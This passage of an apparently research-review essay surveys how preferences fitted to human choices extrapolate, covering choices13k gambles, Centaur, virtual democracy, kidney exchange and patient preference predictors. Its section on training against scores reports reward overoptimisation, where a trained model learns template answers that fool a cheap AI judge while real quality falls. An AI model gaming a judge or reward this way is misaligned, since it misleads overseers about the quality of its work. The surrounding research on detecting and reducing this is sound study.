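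The larger study analysed only 52 people, and the smaller one 19. In a follow-up study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 404 people completed three to five sessions each. They changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, more often when a pair involved more trade-offs. Models trained on the least stable people's answers had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher than models trained on the most stable people's. For the least stable group, the errors generally grew as the training answers got older.

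Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been either getting tired or working out what mattered to them. A developer should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but the choices look the same either way. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

Interviews can reveal changes of mind and uncertainty that a record of final choices would miss. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the public about the same kind of decision. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgements, some of whom said that more information about the patients might change their minds.

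Answers can also change over longer periods and on more familiar subjects. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) examines a US survey that asked 3,712 people in 2007 and again in 2009 how willing they were to take financial risks. On a four-level scale, 41% chose a different level the second time, though only 7.5% moved by two or more levels. The financial crisis presumably changed some people's minds, but the average answer hardly changed.

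### From familiar cases to unprecedented ones

All of these ratings concern outcomes inside the data, so they don't directly show how stable people's preferences are over things that have never happened. Some of the evidence suggests those preferences would be even less stable than the ones about chatbot replies and kidney patients. Close calls and multiple trade-offs made answers less stable, and many unprecedented outcomes would involve both. People also can't practise on such outcomes, and practice helped to steady preferences in Hoeffler and Ariely's experiment.

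But the most erratic scores in PRISM were for greetings, which are familiar to everyone. And people chose almost perfectly consistently between fictional patients when one had a much stronger claim. Instability seems to depend on how close the choice is and how much the person cares, and it's unclear whether novelty adds to it. The islanders might consistently want to keep their bridge but change their minds from week to week about whether a tunnel or a ferry should replace it.

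A study could separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty. Researchers would write pairs of outcomes, half of them familiar and half unprecedented, and match the two halves on how evenly people split and how hard they find the choice. Participants would judge each pair several times over some months, in different wordings and with a "no opinion" option. If people changed their answers more often on unprecedented pairs than on equally difficult familiar ones, novelty itself would explain the difference. The researchers would need roughly 600 repeated answers for each type of pair to distinguish a 20% rate of changed answers from a 14% rate, or somewhat more if a few people supplied most of the answers.

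*HorizonBench* (2026) already uses part of this design. Its 160 participants rated the same 52 items in seven surveys and forecast their own future ratings at two-week intervals. They also rated preferences connected with events they were planning, and researchers recorded what became of the plans. Researchers could also use this method with people facing something new, such as islanders whose bridge will close next spring, to check whether their early answers were accurate. Someone can give the same mistaken answer seven times, so the researchers would have to ask again after the bridge closed.

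## Tests of trained models beyond their data

Researchers can test a trained model without waiting for new events. They fit it to some recorded choices and compare its predictions with other choices they held back. The test is easy when the two sets of choices are alike, and harder when the second set involves different people, questions or kinds of outcome. Many of these tests use gambles, because a few numbers describe a gamble completely and researchers can invent as many as they like.

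### Thirteen thousand gambles

Machine learning was slow to improve on economists' theories of how people choose between gambles. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, blamed this mainly on a shortage of data, and presented a dataset with more than 240,000 human judgements on over 13,000 problems. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and co-authors used a collection of such data, called choices13k, to train a series of neural networks with progressively fewer constraints. The most constrained networks had to follow the form of an existing theory, such as expected utility. The least constrained network could combine prizes and probabilities in any way, and it predicted people's choices best. According to *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology*, in the resulting theory people mix several known strategies, depending on details of each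 gamble such as its best and worst prizes.

Peterson and co-authors had tested their networks on gambles from the same online dataset used to train them. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) also tested similar networks on a second dataset, in which 446 people in Israeli laboratories had faced 150 problems. A network fitted to the laboratory choices typically misjudged the share of people who would pick a gamble by 7 percentage points on new laboratory problems, but by 17 points on online problems. A network fitted to the online choices was off by 11 points on online problems and 14 on laboratory problems, even though it had learned from far more gambles than the laboratory network.

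The main difference was that online participants' choices were closer to 50–50 than laboratory participants' choices, even when one gamble was plainly better. Suppose gamble A pays $96 with a probability of 90%, $14 with 5% and $12 with 5%. Gamble B pays $96 with 85%, $90 with 5% and $12 with 10%. A offers at least as good a chance as B of winning any given sum or more. In most problems like this, between 84% and 100% of laboratory participants chose the better gamble, compared with 62% to 97% of online participants.

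Thomas and colleagues could explain over half of the discrepancy by assuming that 28% of the online workers guessed and that the rest chose like the laboratory participants, but less decisively. They estimate that a gamble that 95% of people would choose in the laboratory gets about 76% of the choices online. Its fitted lead shrinks from 2.9 to 1.2, and a model fitted to the online data would apply the same error to every new gamble. Testing the model on held-back online choices would not reveal this error, just as it would not reveal the effect of an anchor that everyone had seen.

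The two groups faced few of the same gambles, so Thomas and colleagues had to compare the networks' predictions instead of people's answers to identical questions. Noise also did not explain a good part of the discrepancy. But even with a dataset of 13,000 problems, the networks' predictions clearly still depended on the circumstances in which people had answered them.

### Simple theories and flexible learners

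A network may also fail because the new gambles differ from those it was trained on. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) gathered answers from 44 groups of participants in 14 earlier papers. The participants had said what guaranteed sum they would value as much as a given gamble. The researchers fitted models to one group's answers and tested them on another's.

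Two of the models, expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, were economic theories with a few adjustable numbers. Cumulative prospect theory values gains and losses separately and allows for people giving probabilities too much or too little weight. The other two were flexible machine-learning methods. A random forest averages many decision trees, and kernel regression relies most on similar gambles in the data.

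When Andrews and colleagues trained and tested models within one group, both flexible learners beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, but by small margins. Prospect theory's error was on average 6% larger than the random forest's. The theories were more reliable when the models were tested on a group they had not been trained on. The researchers divided each model's error on the new group by the smallest error that any of the models could achieve when fitted directly to that group. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest, so the random forest sometimes transferred as well but could also do much worse.

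In an example from the paper, people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree trained only on this answer predicts $3 for every gamble. Expected utility, fitted to the same answer, also predicts $3 for this gamble. For a gamble that pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, the tree still predicts $3, even though the worst possible result is $10. Expected utility predicts just under $11. The predictions differ because expected utility assumes a relationship between gambles, which the tree could not learn from a single answer.

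The theories had no such advantage when only the people changed. In one of the 14 papers, groups from 30 countries valued nearly the same 27 gambles, and the random forest transferred between those groups about as well as prospect theory. The forest did worst after training on groups whose gambles all had the same two prizes. Its error then averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times otherwise. More answers about those two prizes wouldn't have helped, but training on three groups instead of one narrowed the difference.

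This is good evidence for building structure into a model, provided that the structure is right. Rabin's calculation shows how badly a model with the wrong structure can extrapolate. Economists have spent decades finding mathematical forms that suit gambles with one or two prizes. Nobody has done the same for most of what reward models score, and it isn't obvious which numbers should describe the loss of a bridge.

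### One model for 160 experiments

Another approach is to collect much more varied data. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, further trained the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 on records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a participant's next choice from a written account of the experiment and the participant's choices so far.

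Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on data increasingly unlike what it was trained on. The table shows their scores converted into the average probability (geometric mean) that each model gave to the choices participants made.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar experiment, new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
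| Three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None |

The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. The test with three slot machines was a smaller change than it sounds, because Centaur's training data included experiments with two machines and with more than three. The training data did not include logical reasoning, and on that test Centaur improved on Llama but still gave people's answers a low probability. Centaur did well in six further experiments of unfamiliar kinds, including moral decisions and economic games.

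Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspect that Centaur exploits superficial regularities, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers. They first took four experiments and replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. Centaur's predictions got worse but still beat those of the specialised models on all four. On two of the four, they did so even when Centaur was given only a string of past choices. The changed instructions weaken the first test as evidence against Centaur, because the participants whose choices it had to predict had never received them.

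Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. Hiding what participants saw and the feedback they got removed about 76% of what the models had learned and pushed them below chance, so the models were using more than people's past choices. In a comparison of eight of the models, the average penalty per choice differed by at most 0.028 on familiar experiments but by 0.244 on eighteen new ones. All fourteen beat the best language model that lacked the extra training when tested on familiar experiments, but only three did so on the new ones. A developer who had tested only on new participants would have had little warning of these failures.

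*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) raises a further criticism, about how Centaur behaves when it has no human choices to follow. The paper uses a game with two slot machines, one of which pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%. The payout rates swap after 50 rounds. A rule that repeats the previous choice will correctly predict most choices of a player who learns to switch, because the player switches rarely, but the same rule may never switch when it plays by itself. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices well one at a time, but in some runs on its own it stayed with the first machine long after the swap.

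Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur on its own in a related game, and found that it earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues tested the same game and found that Centaur lacked people's tendency to explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. A model can therefore match people's average earnings without sharing this tendency. This matters for outcomes outside the data, because anyone forecasting how islanders would adapt to years without a bridge has to feed each predicted choice into the next prediction, with no real choices to correct the errors.

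Pirolli (2025) argues more generally in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Such a model might still be useful. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) had AI agents develop theories of how people choose between two products described by up to five ratings. The agents tested their theories only on Centaur's simulated choices. In ten experiments with real people, the better of the two final theories was typically off by about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 and 40 for two standard rules of thumb. Theories the agents developed from those people's own choices were off by 13.

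Jagadish and colleagues point out that their method doesn't need Centaur to be accurate in every respect, as long as its choices support the same theory that people's choices would. Their task was also similar to one in Centaur's training data. For experiments less like the training data, they recommend going back to human participants. This is sensible, but it isn't possible when the aim is to predict a choice that nobody can yet make.

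### When training pursues the score

In all of these tests, the researchers chose questions without looking for ones the model would get wrong. But reinforcement learning favours answers that the reward model overrates. Overoptimisation occurs when training keeps raising the score after the answers stop getting better for people.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton were the first to systematically measure overoptimisation of learned reward models, in 2022. Asking people to judge the answers at every stage would have been expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and then optimised against the smaller models. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

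In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a newer kind of training. Developers now often write a rubric, or list of criteria, for each question and have an AI judge check which criteria an answer meets. Yang and colleagues used this method with a cheap judge to train a language model with 8 billion parameters on medical questions. Every 20 training steps, they tested the model on a separate set of difficult medical questions. Both the cheap judge and a stronger judge, which cost twenty times as much and was not used in training, marked the answers.

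Both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%, giving the appearance of steady progress. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues give little weight to the size of the difference between the two scores, since either judge may be too strict or too generous. They give more weight to the scores moving in opposite directions, which a constant bias could not cause. A bias that grew as the answers changed could cause this, and the stronger judge could have such a bias because it is also an AI system. The researchers therefore looked at which criteria the weaker judge passed too easily and how the answers had changed. Both findings suggested that the model had learned to write to a template. For example, a well-organised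 bulleted summary can satisfy a criterion about clarity on every question, regardless of its content.

One remedy was to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would always earn a reward. The final score on the science questions was then about 53%, compared with 46% without the change. Even with the change, the score ended 16 to 18 points below its peak.

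The rewards in this study came from written criteria, not from a function fitted to human choices, but there is a mathematical reason to expect similar trouble with fitted functions. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Lukas Fluri and co-authors proved that a low enough average error guarantees that optimising the reward will turn out well, but also that, for any fixed level of error, there are realistic sets of data for which it can turn out badly. The usual precaution of keeping the trained system close to the original doesn't remove the problem.

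Suppose a reward model is exactly right about 9,999 of every 10,000 outcomes in the data and overrates the remaining one by 100 points. Its average error is 0.01, so it would pass almost any test on choices held out from the same data. But a system that maximises the score might produce the overrated outcome every time, and the model's average error on that system's outputs would be 100. An outcome that never appears in the data adds nothing to the average error measured there, however wrong its score is.

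### Scoring every possible word

When answers are very short, researchers can look for overrated outcomes by scoring every possible answer. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* with ten publicly available reward models, nine of them from the top twenty on a standard leaderboard. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. A token is a word, fragment of a word, symbol or piece of computer code that the model reads as one unit, and each vocabulary had about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

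The highest scores mostly went to sensible answers. One model scored love, wonder and hope highest, while another from the same developer put freedom first. One of these two models gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the other mostly to scraps of code. Several models also gave very low scores to words for gay people, Black people and Jews. Christian and colleagues think this may be a side effect of training against harmful answers, because these words often appear in the examples that people rejected. If so, the models applied a pattern that was useful for spotting abuse to a question where it made no sense.

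To compare the models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things, people or ideas from Wikipedia and say which they rank higher. More than 12,000 users had made 1.8 million comparisons among some 7,500 items. Five of the reward models ranked unconditional love first, and one ranked the sports bra first. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the human ranking, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, a model and the website put about 65% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78% of pairs.

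Agreement between the models and people was worst at the bottom of the list, with a correlation of only 0.08 among the hundred items that people ranked lowest. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it substantially higher. A system that has to avoid disasters most needs an accurate ranking at this end of the list.

The comparison is not entirely fair. The website's users chose to take part and could see pictures, and "Which do you rank higher?" is a vague question. The reward models also scored something different, which was how good a text is as an answer. "The Holocaust" and a scrap of code are both terrible answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, so a low score doesn't show how much people would want to prevent the event a text describes.

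*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and co-authors, comes closer to scoring states of the world. They described possible events in a sentence each, asked language models which of two they would prefer, and fitted a utility function to the answers. Larger models' choices fitted such a function better, and some of the functions assigned unequal values to the lives of people in different countries. These were the models' own choices, not predictions of what people would choose. Their consistency is a reason to treat the fitted function as a description of the model, but it isn't evidence that people have matching preferences, because a model could consistently rank unprecedented events that people had never thought about.

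### From a paintbrush to modelling clay

Some learned rewards carry over to new objects. Suppose a robot watches someone put a paintbrush into a bag. The person may want the robot to pack paintbrushes, art supplies or anything with a handle, and the demonstration alone doesn't show which. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer the intention behind such demonstrations. The model compares what the person did with other movements the robot could have made in the same scene, and sums up the difference in a phrase such as "pack art supplies".

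When the robot later comes across modelling clay, the language model judges whether clay serves the same intention. If so, the robot treats the clay as though it were the paintbrush and applies the reward function it has learned. Otherwise, it treats the clay as irrelevant.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks, drawing on a pool of over 50 objects and using different ones for training and testing. The robot had to predict which of two movements the person would prefer. GIFT did better than methods that match objects by appearance, which wrongly pair a paintbrush with a dish scrubber, or by name, which wrongly pair it with a toothbrush. It beat the next best method by 7% on the two simpler tasks and by 20% on the two harder ones. On a real robot arm, it also favoured packing the clay and putting a phone away with the valuables.

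These are real successes at extrapolation, and their causes are fairly clear. The robot's reward function never had to score clay itself, because the language model had learned from human writing that clay is an art supply, which connected the new object to a familiar one. The researchers had also decided in advance what the simulated person wanted, so there was a definite intention to recover.

If the robot's builders used GIFT to score an outcome that nobody has classified, such as the closure of an island's only bridge, the language model would have to match it to something in the data, perhaps a week of roadworks, or treat it as irrelevant. The present version can't decline to answer, which Amin and colleagues list as a limitation. They suggest that a future version could measure its uncertainty and ask the user.

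### Where the right answers come from

To measure a model's error, researchers need a correct answer to compare with its prediction. Participants supplied these answers for gambles, and the researchers supplied them in GIFT's simulations. Andrews and colleagues use such comparisons to estimate the range of likely errors in a case that nobody has checked. If a model is trained on one of their 44 groups, its error on a new group has at least an 81% chance of falling within the middle 90% of the errors already measured. This holds only if the new group comes from the same source as the old ones.

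They also allow for a new group from a different source. Suppose groups of any given kind are at most G times more or less common there than among the original 44. Then, even after adjusting the range to allow for the difference, the guaranteed chance is only

1.9 × 43 / (44 + G²) − 1

This is 70% when G is 2, 36% when G is 4 and 2% when G is 6. It is below zero for any larger whole number, so the formula guarantees nothing. If the new source can produce a kind of group that the old one never could, no value of G is large enough.

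Andrews and colleagues discuss McFadden's railway forecast as a case that doesn't fit their basic assumption, because travel before and after a new railway opens can't be treated as two draws from the same source. Their method could still work for someone with a record of many similar forecasts and their outcomes. A planner could conceivably collect such a record for railways, but not for a kind of event that has never happened.

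Engineers can test a reward model beyond its training data by holding out the most extreme cases they have. For example, they could train a thermostat's reward model on people's ratings of rooms between 16 and 22 degrees and test it at 25. If it did badly, they would know not to trust it at 45. Even if it did well, that would only be evidence about 25 degrees, and they would still need people's ratings of hotter rooms to find out where its predictions become wrong.

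For some outcomes, nobody can supply those judgements in time. Developers already use stronger AI systems as judges where people would be too slow or too expensive, as Yang and colleagues did. Doctors had written the criteria for the medical test questions in that study, so a person could in principle have checked the AI judge's marks. If the judge had to score a future that no one has lived through, it would be extrapolating too, and agreement between the two models might mean only that they had made the same mistake.

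## Decisions made on predicted preferences

Some researchers have designed systems that predict what people would choose in a case those people have never seen. Instead of waiting for a human judgement, the systems either act on the prediction or recommend that someone else does. The reason is usually practical. When a car's brakes fail, there is no time to ask people what it should do, and a patient in a coma can't answer questions.

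### Letting models vote

Computer scientists call one such method virtual democracy. Each participant repeatedly chooses between two options, and a computer fits a separate model to each person's choices. When a new case comes up, each person's model ranks the available options as that person might have, and a voting rule combines the rankings.

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, built such a system with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers with surplus food call the charity, a dispatcher picks an organisation to receive the food, and a volunteer drives it there. Each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place on a busy day. The donations were also unevenly shared, with 20% of the recipient organisations receiving 70% of them. The charity wanted to reduce the dispatchers' workload and share the food more fairly, but its staff were unsure how to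 weigh a recipient's need against the length of the drive.

The 23 participants were staff, donors, volunteers and people who worked for recipient organisations. Each compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in features such as local poverty, travel time and weeks since they last received a donation. The computer learned a weight for each feature and scored a recipient by adding up its weighted features. Fifteen participants also wrote scoring rules, then chose whether those rules or the learned model should represent them.

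*WeBuildAI* reports results for 14 of these people on 50 new comparisons. On average, the learned models predicted 83% of their owners' answers, and the handwritten rules predicted 78%. The best learned model predicted 94% of its owner's answers and the worst predicted 56%.

Ten of the fifteen chose the learned model to vote on their behalf. The director of a shelter did not, even though the learned model predicted 90% of his answers and his own rule predicted only 76%, because he distrusted his answers to the comparisons and thought that a policy should follow from principles.

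A member of the charity's staff found that comparing pairs made her think about daily logistics, so her learned model gave a lot of weight to travel time. When she wrote a rule instead, she favoured recipients in poor areas. This is a failure of procedure invariance, but she saw both results and chose the learned model. Another participant had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones, and decided while writing a rule that size shouldn't matter. These participants were partly forming their preferences as they worked, with several hours of help from the researchers. That is closer to the careful process Slovic recommends than to the usual way of collecting choice data.

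Lee and colleagues combined the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. Suppose there are three possible recipients. One model ranks the shelter first, the pantry second and the school third, and another ranks the pantry first, the school second and the shelter third. First place earns two points, second place earns one and third place earns none, so the pantry wins with three points, ahead of the shelter with two and the school with one.

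Almost all the participants thought some groups should have more influence than others. On average they gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Only three staff members took part, so each of their models had about 15% of the votes. The people who eat the food had no votes. Lee and colleagues left them out partly because the charity had no contact details for them, and relied on the recipient organisations to represent their interests.

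The researchers then ran the system on 1,760 past donations and compared its first choices with what the dispatchers had done. On a scale where 0 means that every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means that one gets them all, inequality fell from 68 to 42. The food would have gone to somewhat poorer areas, and the median trip would have been 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. The comparison did not test whether volunteers would have agreed to make these trips.

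The comparisons covered the realistic range of each feature, so a new donation, like the railway in McFadden's forecast, was mostly a new combination of familiar features. The models would have had much less relevant data if a flood had closed half the city's food pantries.

### A million voters and a car without brakes

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, had already applied a similar method on a much larger scale. Their data came from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups it should kill. About 1.3 million people had made 18 million choices. The groups differed in 22 features, including whether people were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and the number of each of 20 character types, such as a female doctor or a dog.

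A car can't evaluate 1.3 million models in a split second, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the models' weights in advance to make one summary model. When the car faces a choice, it picks the option the summary model scores highest. The researchers prove that this option would win or tie under any of the common voting rules if the summary model stands in for the voters.

Averaging weights gives more influence to voters whose models show larger leads, so the result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose two voters' models put swerving ahead by 0.5 each, while a third puts staying on course ahead by 2. Swerving would win a vote two to one, but its average lead is (0.5 + 0.5 − 2)/3, or about −0.33, so the car stays on course. The third voter's larger lead may mean only that this person answered more consistently, not that they cared more.

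Each voter had answered only about 14 questions, too few to determine a separate weight for each of 22 features. With simulated voters and only 10 features, models trained on 30 comparisons per voter picked the right winner 84.3% of the time. The researchers expect much of the error to cancel out across so many people, and they report that later work improved the individual models by assuming that voters resemble one another.

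With two options, the summary model agreed with the individual models in 98.2% of test cases. This figure measures how much the averaging lost. It doesn't show that the system chose what the voters would have chosen. Noothigattu and colleagues say they couldn't test this, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted on a new case.

A real car would also usually have to compare risks, such as a 30% chance of hitting one person and a 5% chance of hitting three, whereas on the website somebody was certain to die. The data don't include probabilities or degrees of injury, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. They also question whether a car should take gender or profession into account. They intended the system only for emergencies in which every technical option for avoiding harm has failed and the law doesn't settle the matter.

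*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to using Moral Machine as a benchmark for ethical decisions, because doing so treats survey data as a proxy for moral facts. A car that scored perfectly would only have matched the preferences of the website's visitors. Noothigattu and colleagues would partly agree. They proposed aggregating opinions because philosophers have not agreed on the principles, and they wanted later versions to include ethical and legal rules, with the vote as a fallback.

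### Breaking ties over kidneys

A kidney exchange is for patients who each have a willing donor with the wrong blood or tissue type. Two patients can swap donors if each patient's donor suits the other patient. Several countries use algorithms to find these swaps. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) added preferences learned from the public to one of these algorithms in a simulation.

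In a first survey, 100 online workers said which features of a patient a policy should and shouldn't take into account. The three most popular were age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 workers then imagined having one kidney to give to one of two patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had been light or heavy drinkers before their diagnosis, and were either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. This makes eight types of patient, and every worker compared all 28 pairs.

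Freedman and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model and gave the most popular patient type, a healthy young light drinker, a score of 1. An otherwise identical patient in remission from cancer scored 0.236, and an old heavy drinker in remission scored 0.003. These scores are on a different scale from the rewards described earlier. The chance of choosing one patient over another is that patient's score divided by the sum of the two scores, so the model predicts that the first patient would be chosen over the second 81% of the time.

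An algorithm that maximised the total score would save one patient of the first type and let four of the second type die, because 4 × 0.236 is less than 1. The workers had never compared one patient with four, so Freedman and colleagues thought it wrong to use the scores for such decisions. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, and uses the scores only to choose among sets of swaps that reach that number.

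In simulations of five years of matching, the ordinary algorithm found a match for about 62% of patients of every type. The new one, which added only a rule for breaking ties, matched the same share overall, but it matched healthy young light drinkers nearly twice as often as old heavy drinkers in remission. The three types with the highest scores gained matches, and the three with the lowest lost them. The rule had a large effect on pairs who were hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB, and almost none on other pairs.

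The researchers also replaced the scores with equally spaced ones, from 1 down to 0.993, and got almost the same matches, so only the order of the eight types mattered. This makes the system less vulnerable to the errors of scale that affected prices for unpleasant noises. But Boerstler and colleagues found that individuals often change their minds about difficult kidney cases. Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They want patients, donors and surgeons to help set the weights for one, with expert advice on questions such as the outlook for someone in remission.

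### What would the patient have chosen?

When a patient can't make decisions, doctors usually turn to a relative or another surrogate. In most US states the surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. This often means predicting a choice about a condition the patient has never experienced.

In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their surrogates separately guessed the answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) adds that surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin, and that several studies found doctors did worse.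 Talking about the patient's wishes in advance didn't make surrogates more accurate either. According to *I Wish I Knew*, such conversations seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

Shalowitz and colleagues tried replacing the surrogate with a rule based on opinion surveys. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios with the necessary data, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are higher than the 68% in the review, probably because these scenarios were easier.

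The two methods can be equally accurate and still be wrong about different people. In one survey of 1,311 American adults, 75% said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts this answer for everyone, so it's wrong about every patient who would want to be kept alive. A daughter who knows that her father is one of them might get his case right, even if daughters in general are no more accurate than the rule.

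In 2014 Annette Rid and Wendler developed the idea into a proposal for a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and experiences, and about which treatments they would choose in hypothetical situations. A statistical model would then estimate how likely a patient was to want a particular treatment.

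A Swiss team has since built an early version with machine learning. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents it as the first proof of concept, using data on 1,811 people from a survey of health and ageing. Its average accuracy was 70.6%, about the same as surrogates usually achieve. Figures like this need to be compared with the accuracy of predicting the majority's answer for everyone. If 70% of people want a treatment, a program that always predicts yes will be right 70% of the time without using any information about the patient.

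A predictor could be useful even if it were no more accurate than the family. Suppose each is right 78% of the time about a yes-or-no decision, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 66% of patients and be right in 93% of those cases. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the prediction doesn't help the family decide whether to change their minds. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because both are likely to be wrong about the same difficult cases.

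### Evidence about other people

Shalowitz and colleagues describe a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If 90% of men like him would refuse antibiotics, the researchers would count this as strong evidence that he would too.

Critics reply that a patient's predicted preference is evidence about other people. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin called this the problem of naked statistical evidence. Suppose that 100 people are watching a football match, and that 10 bought tickets and 90 climbed over the fence. A spectator picked at random is probably one of the 90, but few judges would fine somebody on that basis alone. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* makes the related objection that treatment should depend on the patient's own values, not on correlations with race, age or social class.

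The comparison with a court is inexact because a judge who lacks evidence can let the spectator go, while a doctor must either give the antibiotics or withhold them. Sometimes a doctor can treat the patient while looking for better evidence, which is a reason not to rush to withhold treatment on the basis of a statistic. But if the search finds nothing, the doctor still has to decide without that evidence.

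In 2022, EJ Jardas, David Wasserman and Wendler replied to the critics' objections that a predictor ignores the patient's freedom to choose and relies on evidence the patient wouldn't have used. They concluded that neither objection is a reason to reject a tool that could make substituted judgement more accurate. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, which reports a survey of German doctors, points out that whether a predictor supports autonomy depends on what autonomy means. If it means making the decision oneself, neither a predictor nor a surrogate provides it. If it means being treated in line with one's own preferences, an accurate prediction helps, though less so for patients whose preferences are unusual for their age or background.

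In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tried to answer the objection by proposing to train a language model further on material by or about the individual patient. This might include emails, health records, questionnaires and social media posts. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), they say they haven't yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They cite a study in which a language model given interviews with people predicted their attitudes and values about 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. That is encouraging, but the study was not about medical treatment.

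Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who also worked on the Swiss predictor, doubt that a personalised version would always reflect the individual patient. If a patient's records contain nothing relevant, the language model may fall back on the views most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that engineers can test for and perhaps fix. But it is serious for novel situations, which patients are least likely to have written about. A family might then receive a general statistic without realising that it isn't specific to the patient. Kang and colleagues found a similar drift towards an average answer when they gave neural networks unfamiliar images and text.

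Starke and Jox argue that respecting a patient requires understanding the reasons behind their preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether a patient would want treatment, even if nobody knows why. They add that a language model can produce reasons for people to check. For example, it might find a 1990 email in which the patient told a friend that he would never want to live like the friend's father, who couldn't communicate after a stroke. The family could then read the email and judge its importance. In a case like this, the model may help more by finding the email than by predicting the patient's preference.

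### Preferences that change with illness

Patients may not know what they will want when they are ill. Earp and colleagues accept that a serious illness can change a person deeply, and they quote critics who say that people are bad at predicting their own future preferences. If a patient recovers and approves of the treatment, this doesn't prove that they would have approved beforehand, and nobody can ask a patient who has died.

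Defenders of these predictors reply that a predictor is only meant to find out what the patient wanted when last able to decide. Living wills and relatives' memories also rely on earlier preferences, so they have the same weakness. That is a fair answer to anyone who would trust a living will but not a predictor, but it doesn't show that the earlier preference is the right one to follow. It also doesn't fix the training data. A predictor fitted to surveys learns from what people say about conditions that most of them have only imagined, so at best it predicts how the patient would have filled in the questionnaire.

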